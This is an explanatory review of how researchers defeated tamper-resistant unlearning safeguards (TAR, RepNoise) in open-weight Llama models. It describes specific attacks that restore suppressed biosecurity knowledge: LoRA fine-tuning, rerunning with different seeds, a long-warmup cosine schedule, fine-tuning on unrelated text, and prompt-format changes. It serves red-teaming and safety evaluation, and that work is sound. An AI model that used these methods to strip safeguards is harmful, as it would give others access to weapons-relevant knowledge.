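Much of the headline result depended on the patch, a single addition to the training list. TAR's average was 7.5 points better than RMU's without the patch and 26.4 points better with it. The developers could make the patch because they found the attack before the release. They acknowledge that they could not do the same for copies people had already downloaded. They expected the LoRA weakness to be easy to fix but reported no attempt to patch it.

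### Average against worst case

Qi and colleagues' main objection to how the developers reported these results is that an average over 28 attacks depends on how many attacks of each kind are included. Twenty were versions of the same fine-tuning procedure on the same Pile text. Only two used LoRA, so the most effective attack had little influence on the average. Adding five more batch sizes that TAR could resist would have improved the average without making the model safer.

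Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% on WMDP-Bio and two LoRA attacks bring it to 65%. The average is

(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 = 30.6%

which looks like a safeguard that held. If full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA counted equally, the average would be 46.5%. An attacker who knows about LoRA gets 65% every time.

The developers' actual average of 31.3% is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from 28 attacks that each reached 31.3%, or from four that restored the unprotected model's full 70.5% and 24 that left it just below 25%. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model.

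Qi and colleagues distinguish between whether an ordinary user is likely to remove a safeguard by accident and whether a determined attacker can remove it on purpose. An average over typical fine-tuning runs is a reasonable way to assess the first. For the second, the relevant number is the highest score that any attack reaches, because an attacker can choose the attack and discard the ones that fail. TAR's developers were concerned with malicious use, and they wrote in their abstract that adversaries could not remove the safeguards. Judged by the highest score, their own LoRA results had already shown that adversaries could.

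TAR may have resisted one kind of attack for 5,000 steps, but LoRA fine-tuning overcame it within 1,000, and an attacker has no reason to choose the slower attack. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of a model's pretraining data, concluded that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps.

There is a good case for averages in research, though. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard withstands can measure incremental progress. Most of the attacks in their suite removed the earlier safeguards, while only a few removed TAR. If the table had reported only worst cases, all of these methods would have scored close to the unprotected model, and researchers could not have seen that TAR improved on the others. A method that makes attackers choose their attack carefully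 may also be worth developing further, even if it is not ready to protect a released model.

Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be useful, but say the calculation should account for clusters of similar attacks. The 28-attack average is therefore a less informative measure of progress than it appears, since a method that did well on Pile text and badly on everything else could still get a good score. The developers could have kept the benefits of both approaches by reporting the worst result within each family of attacks, treating LoRA as its own family.

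## Outside reruns of the fine-tuning attacks

Qi and colleagues objected to the way TAR's developers averaged their results. They also reran several of the developers' attacks with small changes, keeping the same optimizer, peak learning rate and number of steps, and recovered most of the restricted biology knowledge. The developers then confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary from run to run. They found that a fault in their data loading had hidden this variation, and they repeated their tests with attacks half as long.

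### The group and the model they tested

The group's ten members came from Princeton University and Google, and the Princeton members ran all the experiments on Llama models. Some had worked on closely related problems. Peter Henderson had led the earlier work on self-destructing models, and Nicholas Carlini had broken many published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause model errors. The group saw a parallel with that field, where defenses published over a decade have kept failing against slightly adapted attacks.

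They picked TAR and another defense, RepNoise, because the developers of both had stated a threat model and described when their method fails. They also kept in contact with the TAR team to check that they had reimplemented the work correctly, and each group thanks members of the other in its paper. A simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain what they found.

The group had already finished testing TAR-Bio-v1 when the developers released TAR-Bio-v2 in October 2024. The fine-tuning results here are for TAR-Bio-v2, so the contaminated retain set used for TAR-Bio-v1 cannot explain them. But the scores in the August 2024 paper came from TAR-Bio-v1, so these results are not an exact replication. The developers trained both checkpoints with the same method and settings, which makes a large difference between them less likely.

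Qi and colleagues tested six attack configurations, four from the developers' list and two of their own. All six ran for 1,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, one of the two rates TAR's simulated attackers used in training. The computation column gives the group's rough estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in one run.

| Attack | Designed by | Computation | Result on WMDP-Bio |
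|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: forget-set text, constant rate, batches of 64 | TAR's developers | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Plain, but batches of 32 | TAR's developers | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Plain, but 30-step warmup | TAR's developers | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Plain, but LoRA | TAR's developers | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ | Largely broke the safeguard |
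| Forget-set text, 100-step warmup, cosine decay | Qi and colleagues | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | Consistently recovered most of the score |
| Retain-set text only, 100-step warmup, cosine decay | Qi and colleagues | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | Largely restored the score |

### Repeating an attack with other seeds

In its simplest test, the group used the developers' released code to run three of the full-parameter attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The developers had reported a score of about 45% after the plain attack and about 25% after the other two. In the group's tests, the highest-scoring run of each attack passed 60%. Those runs recovered at least 77% of the gap between the score expected from guessing and the unprotected model's 70.5%.

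The developers' figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the reruns give no reason to think the developers misreported anything. But for two of the attacks, the same settings could either leave the model near the level of guessing or restore most of its knowledge. Scores for these attacks differed between runs by about 35 points or more, far more than lucky guessing could explain.

Variation between runs probably explains why halving the batch size seemed to make the attack 20 points weaker in the August 2024 results. Two runs of the same configuration can differ by more than that. The order of the passages usually has only a small effect, but it matters far more here because the first few updates to a TAR model are unstable.

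An attacker can exploit such variation by trying again. If an attack works with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it works at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works in 40% of runs has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of working at least once in five runs. Even at a success rate of 20%, the chance is 67% in five runs and 89% in ten. These success rates are illustrations, not measurements of TAR. The attacker also needs to know which run succeeded, but the WMDP questions are public, so anyone can score each copy and keep the best.

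Repeating a short attack does not require an unusual amount of computation. Five attacks of 1,000 steps take as many steps as one attack of 5,000, and the August 2024 paper had presented TAR as resistant to 5,000-step attacks.

The same arithmetic makes a safeguard hard to test. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has a 22% chance of failing three times in a row. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%, a tester would need to see 59 failures in a row for a single configuration. Qi and colleagues recommend running each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst result, because a defender can't control which seeds attackers use.

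### Changing the training code

Qi and colleagues then reran the attacks, replacing the training program TAR's developers had written with one built around a standard trainer from the software company Hugging Face. With the same checkpoint, text and listed settings, the attacks generally became more stable and more successful.

Two training programs can give different results with the same listed settings because the list leaves out many details, such as which tokens count towards the loss. Programs usually pad short passages with filler so that all passages in a batch have the same length, and counting the filler trains the model partly to predict it. When the group attacked TAR, they left out the filler and counted every other token, to stay close to the developers' procedure. They did not isolate which difference between the two programs made the attacks stronger.

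This leaves the cause open. A safeguard can look strong simply because the attack code is weak, and an attacker is more likely to use a well-tested public library than to write a new trainer. Qi and colleagues therefore advise developers to test defenses with widely used implementations.

### A longer warmup and a falling learning rate

Whether the attack succeeded depended on the random seed, but the group removed most of that dependence by changing the learning-rate schedule. The developers' attack raised the rate over 30 steps and then held it constant. The group's attack raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The peak rate, optimizer, training text, batch size and number of steps stayed the same.

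In the developers' code, the results of the attack with the 30-step warmup had varied widely, and the attack sometimes failed. The group designed a new schedule to keep the unstable first updates small. With this schedule, the attack consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy, and it did even better with the Hugging Face trainer.

The new attack is stronger than the one it replaced even though its learning rates are lower overall, so an evaluator who tried only larger updates would have missed it. At the third step, its learning rate is 6 × 10⁻⁷, less than a third of the rate with a 30-step warmup and 3% of the constant rate in the plain attack. Summed over the whole run, its learning rates are equivalent to about 500 steps at the full rate, compared with 985 for the developers' version.

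Security researchers expect a defense to withstand attacks designed against it, since real attackers can study it too. TAR's developers could argue that the critics tailored this attack to TAR after studying how it works, and that no list of test attacks can anticipate every later idea, but the schedule was quite ordinary. RepNoise's developers had already tested their own defense with cosine decay and a warmup over the first tenth of training, or 100 steps in a run of 1,000. TAR's developers had tested a short warmup and a cosine schedule separately, but had not combined a long warmup with a single decay.

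The experiment changed the warmup and the later decay together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. That matters for understanding the safeguard, but less for judging its security, since the combination worked and required no extra compute. The group estimates that a run with either schedule takes 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The figures are approximate because their profiling tool counted only the main operations, but a schedule changes only one number at each step and should have almost no effect on the total. Five runs of the plain attack would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so attacking with the new schedule takes less compute than trying several seeds.

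### Fine-tuning on text outside the forget set

The group's other new attack used the same schedule but trained only on the retain set, the text that should be free of restricted knowledge. It also largely restored the WMDP-Bio score, with either trainer. This attack took about 2.8 times as much computation as the one on forget-set text. Both used the same number of steps and the same batch size, so the difference was probably due to longer passages.

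Qi and colleagues argue from this result that TAR, like earlier unlearning methods, leaves the knowledge in the weights, so training on unrelated text can bring it back. They advise caution about calling such methods "unlearning".

The argument depends on the retain set being unrelated to the test questions, which is not certain. Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to sort passages from the Pile by whether they concerned cellular biology. The model may have mislabeled some passages, and text on other parts of biology could have ended up in the retain set. However, the attack went through its 42,426 passages only about one and a half times. With so little training, a few stray passages would be unlikely to teach a model most of what an expert-level test requires.

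With some configurations and seeds, fine-tuning TAR-Bio-v2 on the biology forget set also restored its accuracy on the other two parts of WMDP, chemistry and cybersecurity. Biology passages cannot teach a model much about cybersecurity, so this knowledge must have been in the weights already. The biosecurity safeguard had therefore suppressed knowledge well outside its intended subject.

The retain-set result removes one of the few practical obstacles for an attacker, because the attack required no text on the restricted subject. Casper and colleagues had already doubted that the need to find suitable training text would deter many people. An honest user might also restore the knowledge by accident, but not all harmless fine-tuning has this effect. When the developers trained TAR-Bio-v2 on economics text at a tenth of the learning rate, its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

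The attacks simulated during the biosecurity model's training did not include LoRA or fine-tuning on retain-set text alone. The group confirmed that LoRA still largely broke the safeguard in TAR-Bio-v2, using about 20% less computation than the plain attack. Retraining on cleaned data had not fixed the weakness the developers reported in August.

### The same problems in RepNoise

RepNoise, the other defense the group tested, trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions and answers become random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code kept the examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran five seeds, the most harmful run at each of the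 two higher learning rates was almost as bad as for the unprotected model. With the Hugging Face trainer, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and training on only 100 harmless examples largely undid the model's refusals of harmful questions. *Representation Noising* (2024), the RepNoise developers' own paper, had already reported sensitivity to seeds. At one learning rate, the defense lasted for three passes through the data with one seed but failed within a single pass with another, and the developers left out averages over seeds for this reason. The choice of seed can also change which of two defenses looks better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise's harmfulness scores after one attack were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, where lower is better, while a newer defense called BECON scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. The main comparison had used only the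 first seed, the one on which RepNoise did better.

### The data-loader fault

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, replied in the fourth version of their paper, posted on 10 February 2025, about two months after the re-evaluation appeared. They agreed that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks varies with the order of the training data. They reproduced the variation and explained why their original tests had missed it.

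Their code let them choose a random seed for shuffling the passages, but the Hugging Face library that divided the work among several processors replaced it with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. Qi and colleagues described the same problem and added that the library might turn off shuffling altogether. They avoided both faults by shuffling the passages before passing them to the library.

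The fault matters because TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. If those attacks always present passages in certain orders, the model may become more resistant to the resulting sequences of updates than to others. Testing it with the same orders would then overstate its resistance, much as testing a model on its training data overstates its accuracy.

It is hard to tell how much of the August 2024 result came from this. Some of the developers' attacks, including both of the 5,000-step attacks, used text that had no part in TAR's training. These attacks could not have repeated a sequence of passages from training, so the fault does not readily explain why TAR withstood them. Chance might still explain it, because results varied widely between runs.

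### The repeated tests

After correcting the fault, the developers tested the retrained model against 26 attacks of 500 steps. They ran each attack with three seeds and took the average. The model's mean score on WMDP-Bio after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 31.3% in August 2024. These two numbers do not measure the same thing:

| | August 2024 paper | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
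| Score before attack | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Steps per attack | 1,000, or 5,000 in two cases | 500 |
| Data order | Repeated orders from training | Three seeds per attack |
| TAR's average after attack | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| RMU's average after attack | 57.7 | 64.9 |

The two missing attacks are the 5,000-step ones. Shortening the other attacks should have made them easier to withstand, while correcting the data order should have made them harder to withstand. The new checkpoint also started 4.1 points higher, so it would be wrong to conclude that the safeguard became 3.9 points weaker, or that the data-loader fault had improved the original score by only 3.9 points.

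RMU's scores show that comparisons across the two test suites are unreliable. Its accuracy before an attack is the same in both papers, which suggests that the developers tested the same RMU model each time. But its average accuracy after an attack rose by 7.2 points, even though the new attacks were shorter, and the reason is unclear.

Comparisons within the revised suite are sounder, and there TAR still made the knowledge much harder to recover with 500-step attacks than the alternatives did. The four other unlearning methods averaged between 61.3% and 66.0% after an attack, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. TAR averaged 27.1% for chemistry and 28.6% for cybersecurity, only a little above guessing.

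The new suite still did not include the critics' most effective attack, which combined a single cosine decay with a warmup longer than 30 steps, the longest in the suite. The developers acknowledged that TAR's resistance varies against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training.

Using several seeds made the developers' estimate of typical performance more reliable, but averaging over seeds, like averaging over attacks, can understate what an attacker could achieve. If two runs leave a model at 26% and a third raises it to 62%, the average is 38%, even though an attacker would keep the 62% model.

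### The plateau at 500 steps

The developers chose 500 steps because TAR behaved consistently up to about that point. They ran one 1,000-step attack five times, each with a different data order. In all five runs, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps, and then the runs became much more variable. The developers report that the plateau also held for 500 steps in nearly all of their other attacks.

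This is impressive for a method that simulates attacks of only 64 steps. When the developers attacked a model protected with LLMU, another unlearning method, its loss fell in fewer than 20 steps to the level at which knowledge returns.

However, 500 steps is not a very demanding security boundary. Continuing to 1,000 steps only doubles the computation, and from there the outcome depends on the order of the data, which the attacker can change at will. The revised tests also stop at about the point where the runs start to diverge, so their average is weak evidence of how TAR handles the longer attacks that Qi and colleagues had used successfully. The critics ran the new schedule only for 1,000 steps, so their results do not establish whether it would also defeat TAR within 500.

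### A separate test at MIT

In a Master of Engineering thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with both full-parameter fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but results again varied, and the same attack could succeed with some initializations and fail with others.

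In full-parameter fine-tuning, the released checkpoint fixes the initialization (the weights a run starts from), so random variation between runs normally comes from the order of the data. An attacker who uses LoRA can also vary the initialization, because one of LoRA's two small matrices usually starts with random values.

Like the Princeton and Google group, Zhang concluded that TAR has some effect but that an attacker can get past it by chance. In the thesis, Zhang calls this a critical security risk because even one failure of the safeguard can be enough for misuse. With an open-weight model, anyone who succeeds once can also publish the resulting weights, so nobody else has to repeat the attack.

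## Loss and gradient measurements: why a longer warmup defeats TAR

When the same attack succeeds with one data order and fails with another, small differences early in the run must be growing into large ones. To find the cause, Qi and colleagues plotted how training behaved at each step, and they designed their 100-step warmup from what they saw. They concluded that TAR may depend on unstable training at the start of an attack. This is plausible, but it needs some correction for the optimizer they used, and measurements by TAR's developers suggest it is only part of the explanation.

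### The loss and gradient curves

The group recorded the loss on forget-set text and the gradient norm during attacks on TAR-Bio-v2. The gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries, measures how steeply the loss changes around the current weights. The group plotted two of the developers' attacks that TAR sometimes withstood, one with a constant learning rate and a batch size of 32, and one with a 30-step warmup and a batch size of 64.

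In both attacks, the gradient norm was extremely large during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply instead of falling. The first updates had therefore made the model worse at predicting its training text. With the 100-step warmup and cosine decay, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to about zero.

The recovery in the model's WMDP-Bio score is better evidence that it has regained its knowledge of biology than its near-zero loss. The loss alone doesn't show this, because the attack goes through the same passages about eight times and the model could be memorizing them.

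Qi and colleagues suspect that the large early gradients change the weights in large, unintended ways and break the model before it can learn anything. They present this as an inference. It has some support, because they saw the spike first, then predicted that a gentler start would defeat the safeguard, and it did. But the cosine decay later in the run may also have helped defeat it.

### How much smaller the first steps are

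All three schedules peak at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ but take different numbers of steps to reach it. The lower rows of this table show the sum of the learning rates over the first steps, expressed as the equivalent number of updates at the peak rate.

| | No warmup | 30-step warmup | 100-step warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at first update | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of peak rate | 1 | 1/30 | 1/100 |
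| Total after 10 updates | 10 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Total after 30 updates | 30 | 15.5 | 4.65 |
| Total after 100 updates | 100 | 85.5 | 50.5 |

With the 30-step warmup, the loss spiked even though the first update was one-thirtieth of full size. The first three updates add up to only 0.2 of a full-size update. The 100-step warmup passes that total at its sixth update without the same spike, which suggests that the spike doesn't depend only on how far the weights travel. Smaller steps seem to help because the attack recalculates the gradient more often over the same distance and can change direction.

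### What AdamW does with a large gradient

In plain gradient descent, a gradient that is a thousand times larger produces a step that is a thousand times larger. AdamW, which all of these attacks used, works differently. Apart from a small term that shrinks the weights, it changes each weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. AdamW corrects both averages for having started at zero. At the first step m is therefore equal to the gradient g, and v to g². If ε is negligible, the fraction is g/|g|, which is either 1 or −1, and the weight moves by exactly one learning rate however large the gradient is.

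With AdamW's usual settings, no sequence of gradients can move a weight by more than about 1.04 times the learning rate in any of the first ten steps. An exploding gradient therefore cannot by itself cause a huge update, so the simplest form of Qi and colleagues' explanation does not work.

It does work if the gradient is large because the loss curves sharply. As an illustration, suppose the loss is cw² for a single weight w, whose best value is 0 and whose current value is 10⁻⁶. A large c makes the gradient large but doesn't affect AdamW's first step. Without warmup, that step moves the weight to −1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the loss becomes 361 times as large. With a 100-step warmup, the first step moves the weight to 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the loss falls by 36%. A step of normal size can therefore raise the loss greatly when the curvature is high, because the increase is proportional to c.

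AdamW could also prolong the effect of the first few steps, because v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. If a weight's gradients are 100 times their normal size for the first five steps and then return to normal, its updates are about 5% of the learning rate at step 100 and 11% at step 500. An early explosion could therefore stall an attack for hundreds of steps. This follows from the formula, but neither group reports testing whether it happens in TAR.

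The instability explanation also fits the success of LoRA. LoRA libraries usually start one of the two added matrices at zero and the other at small random values. With the developers' settings, the first AdamW update changes a typical entry of a 4,096-column matrix by only about 7% as much as full-parameter fine-tuning would. LoRA may defeat TAR partly because it makes smaller changes. However, it also restricts the direction of those changes, and the published tests do not separate the two effects.

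Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, provide more direct evidence that TAR models are fragile. They attacked six protected models at three learning rates with AdaHessian, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to an estimate of the loss's curvature. They counted a run as diverged if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled. Every run on the TAR model diverged, while none on the unprotected model did. Of the other five protected models, only one had runs that diverged, and only at the highest rate.

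### The developers' plateau

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, explained differently why attacks fail. In the 1,000-step attack, entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps, after which the attacker's loss stopped falling and never went below 7. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100 (geometric mean). They saw the high entropy as the training objective working as intended.

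These findings are compatible with an early spike, since instability may be how the model reaches its high-entropy state. All six simulated attackers started at the full learning rate, so training could favor weights that collapse under a large first step, and it never required the model to withstand an attack that starts with small steps.

The accounts conflict over how general the protection is. In the attack with the long warmup, the loss fell to about zero. This is possible only if the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct tokens, so its entropy on that text must also have been close to zero. The slower start therefore avoided the high-entropy region, which means that the region does not surround the released weights in every direction and the plateau occurs only on particular routes away from them.

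Simulating longer attacks during training produced longer plateaus, which instability in the first steps does not obviously explain. If the model only collapsed at the first update, training against 64 steps instead of 8 would help little. Longer simulations may favor weights that collapse into regions that take an attacker longer to escape.

Rosati and colleagues' tests at different learning rates complicate the picture. They counted the steps an AdamW attack needed to bring the TAR model above 60% on WMDP-Bio, averaged over three seeds. The last column multiplies the steps by the learning rate, as a rough measure of how far the weights could have moved if the rate stayed constant.

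| Learning rate | Steps to 60% | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Not reached in 510 | 0.00051 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 126 | 0.00063 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 0.00061 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 0.00066 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 0.00198 |

At the three middle learning rates, the attack needed almost the same total movement of the weights. It seems more likely that the attacker has to move the weights a certain distance than that TAR blocks the attack at the first step. The run at the lowest rate may have failed only because it stopped slightly short of that distance.

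The result at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is harder to reconcile with either account. That rate lies between the two that TAR's simulated attackers used. The developers reported a plateau of 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, yet this attack succeeded in about 66 steps. The two teams' attacks also differed in other settings, and it is unclear which of these differences matters.

### Obfuscated gradients in image classifiers

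Earlier defenses had also obstructed attackers' optimizers. An attack on an image classifier usually follows the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels to find a tiny change that makes it mislabel the picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) examined defenses that made this gradient useless, for example by adding random noise or a processing step with no usable derivative. The tiny changes that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers could find them by averaging out the noise or substituting an approximate gradient.

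As with these defenses, standard attacks on TAR failed for reasons that an informed attacker could work around, so tests with those attacks overstated the protection. The restricted knowledge was still in the weights, as the attack on retain-set text had indicated. Carlini worked on both the 2018 paper and the TAR re-evaluation, in which Qi and colleagues drew the same lesson, that evaluators should study how a defense works and design attacks against it.

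The image defenses, however, made attacks difficult by leaving attackers with a missing or misleading gradient, whereas someone fine-tuning TAR can calculate the true gradient for each batch and only has to take smaller steps. A bad step in an image attack also spoils only one modified picture, while in fine-tuning it can damage the model the attacker hopes to use, although the attacker can always start again from the original weights.

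Random noise in the gradients does not seem to explain TAR's resistance. Rosati and colleagues tested this by accumulating gradients over ten batches and by raising the batch size to 64, both of which average out noise. Neither change weakened the resistance much for most of the defenses they studied. Averaging did help against the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which suggests that noisy gradients may be part of the obstacle there. They regard the result as evidence, though not proof, that noise is not the main mechanism in most defenses.

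### What theory says about slowing an attacker

Some researchers have tried to make slow training a deliberate and provable defense. At a 2025 workshop, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed "locking" a model by making training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. The 2026 paper on the limits of convergence-rate control develops this idea and shows, with proof, how an attacker can undo it.

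The theory concerns L, a bound on how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. A larger L means sharper curvature, which forces an attacker to use smaller steps. For a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, the best standard method that uses only gradients has a guarantee of coming within ε of the minimum after about

√(2LD²/ε) − 1

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies this number by about 100. The formula describes the worst case for a given L, so it does not prove that a particular fine-tuning run must take that long. Language-model losses are not convex either, and the paper uses a weaker bound for them.

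Rosati and colleagues then prove that a developer can raise the curvature of the loss by changing the weights. Each weight matrix has singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Under assumptions about how the layers combine, the largest singular value of one matrix sets a lower limit on the largest curvature of the whole loss. The limit can be very weak if the neighboring layers barely respond in the stretched direction.

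Their method, SpecDef, multiplies some singular values by a large factor and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. A model that computes y = bax gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001. But in the second version, adding 2 × 10⁻⁵ to b raises the output by 20%, so even a small update can wreck the model. SpecDef does not target particular subjects, and it blocks honest fine-tuning as well as attacks.

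An attacker who recognizes the trick can reverse it by spreading the stretching over more layers. The paper proves that for a network with n layers and a largest singular value of M, adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers can lower that value to the kth root of M. If M is one million, two extra layers for each original one reduce it to 100. In an experiment on a language model with 360 million weights, undoing a factor of 100,000 in all layers required about four times as many parameters, and a factor of ten million required about ten times as many. The number of parameters needed therefore grew more slowly than the factor being undone.

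A second theorem extends the result from SpecDef to a broad class of methods. It assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions whose outputs and first two derivatives cannot grow quickly. Under those conditions, a developer can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, which leaves the model open to the same attack. The theorem does not cover defenses that hinder fine-tuning by means other than raising curvature. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, from Apple, describes one that changes the model's architecture so that fine-tuning needs much more memory, and reports that the defense withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

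These proofs do not establish that TAR must fail. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of earlier defended models had singular values close to those of the unprotected model, with none above about 15, so the defenses did not rely on the kind of inflated curvature the theorems describe. The main text extends the limit to any method that maximizes an attacker's training time, but an appendix says the framework does not rule out the existing methods as a class.

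They suggest that these defenses instead make the loss unusually flat in the directions an attacker needs, while other directions stay steep. A learning rate large enough for the flat directions would then be too large for the steep ones. This could cause both an early spike and a long plateau, but they did not show this for TAR specifically.

To test the idea, they used a mild version of SpecDef as an attack, multiplying singular values in 20 layers by ten to sharpen the flat directions. The unaltered TAR model had stayed near 30% on WMDP-Bio for 510 steps in the same setting. The altered model averaged 51% after about 70 steps, but at least one run diverged. The other six defended models all averaged above 60% without diverging, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker for TAR than for the rest.

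## Tests of the released checkpoints without fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues put questions to the TAR checkpoints without training them further. TAR-Bio-v1 had kept much more of its biology knowledge than its WMDP-Bio score suggested, and changing the prompt format was enough to bring it out. TAR-Bio-v2 no longer had this weakness, but both checkpoints had lost abilities that the developers had not tested, and they often answered harmless questions with garbled text.

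### Prompt formats and TAR-Bio-v1

The standard WMDP test gives the model a question and four lettered answers as plain text. In ordinary use, a chat model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives its input in a chat template, which adds markers for the start and end of the user's message and the start of the reply. It usually also receives a start-of-text token, a marker placed before the first word. The standard test omits both. Qi and colleagues added them separately and together, and recorded the highest-ranked answer letter as before. These are the WMDP-Bio scores in percent:

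| Prompt format | Unprotected model | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (standard) | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start-of-text token | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

Adding the start-of-text token alone raised TAR-Bio-v1's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The group's version of the test had 1,273 biosecurity questions, so the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about 1.2 points, and 39.8% is about twelve standard deviations above guessing. The token contains no information about biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

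The format also changed the unprotected model's score, from 73.2% with the start-of-text token to 50.2% with the chat template added, even though its weights, and therefore its knowledge, were the same. The score probably fell because the test program checks only the first position of the reply, where it picks the most probable of A, B, C and D. With a chat template, a model tends to begin with a sentence instead of a letter. Suppose it gives the word "The" a probability of 97%, B 0.2% and C 0.1%. The program records B, even if the model would have gone on to write that the correct answer is C.

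Qi and colleagues therefore let TAR-Bio-v1 write full replies, using both the chat template and the start-of-text token, and had GPT-4o and human readers extract the chosen answers. With either method, the score was consistently above 45%, about ten points higher than the top-letter score in the same format. A score of 45% is about 43% of the way from guessing to the unprotected model's standard score. GPT-4o saw the questions and could have supplied its own answers, but the human readers' similar result makes this unlikely. Replies with no clear answer counted as wrong, so garbled replies could only have lowered the score.

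For comparison, TAR-Bio-v1 averaged 31.3% after the developers' 28 fine-tuning attacks in August 2024. Asking questions in the model's normal chat format revealed more knowledge than the average attack had appeared to recover. This counts against the safeguard, even though the two figures come from different ways of reading answers. The developers' usual test used the plain format, so their post-attack scores for TAR-Bio-v1 may also have been too low.

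### The contaminated data and the second checkpoint

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to the data contamination they announced in October 2024. They wrote in their code repository that the contamination was in the instruction-following part of the retain set. In the revised paper, they identified this part as Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and replies, and explained that it included biology text that belonged in the forget set. TAR had therefore been training the model to suppress biology in the forget set while preserving it in the retain set.

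This would explain why the format mattered so much. If the stray biology text consisted of questions and replies, training on it would have preserved the model's ability to answer biology questions in a conversation, while training on the forget set suppressed biology in plain passages. Neither group reports testing this explanation directly.

The developers removed the biology text, retrained the model and released it as TAR-Bio-v2 about ten weeks after the first release. Qi and colleagues repeated their tests and confirmed that the weakness was gone. The new checkpoint scored between 24% and 28% in all four top-letter tests, and its score no longer jumped when they read its full replies.

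Qi and colleagues documented the problem, and TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, found its cause and corrected it. The developers credit Qi and colleagues in their revised paper, while Qi and colleagues write that the developers released the new checkpoint independently. Qi and colleagues published their re-evaluation at ICLR 2025, where the TAR paper also appeared.

### Garbled answers about harmless biology

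The second checkpoint was safer, but worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none required knowledge useful for weapons. They measured the fluency of each model's replies by calculating their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is high when words are hard to predict, as in a jumble of unrelated fragments.

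The average perplexity was 3.8 for the unprotected model, 5.0 for TAR-Bio-v1 and 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2. These figures come from plain prompts, the format in which TAR-Bio-v2 did best. With a start-of-text token, its perplexity rose to 91.6, while the unprotected model's was 3.4. When asked to define enzymes, TAR-Bio-v2 produced fragments of several languages and computer code, then repeated "1." over and over.

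Perplexity is a rough measure of quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores low. With a chat template, TAR-Bio-v1's replies had a lower perplexity than the unprotected model's (2.4 compared with 5.8), but that does not mean they were better. The sample replies do, however, leave little doubt that TAR-Bio-v2's output was poor.

The garbling probably comes from the choice of forget set, which was general biology text, much of it presumably harmless. A model that learns to produce noise on such text will probably also produce noise when someone asks about enzymes. Cleaning the retain set may have made this worse by removing text that had preserved the model's ability to discuss biology.

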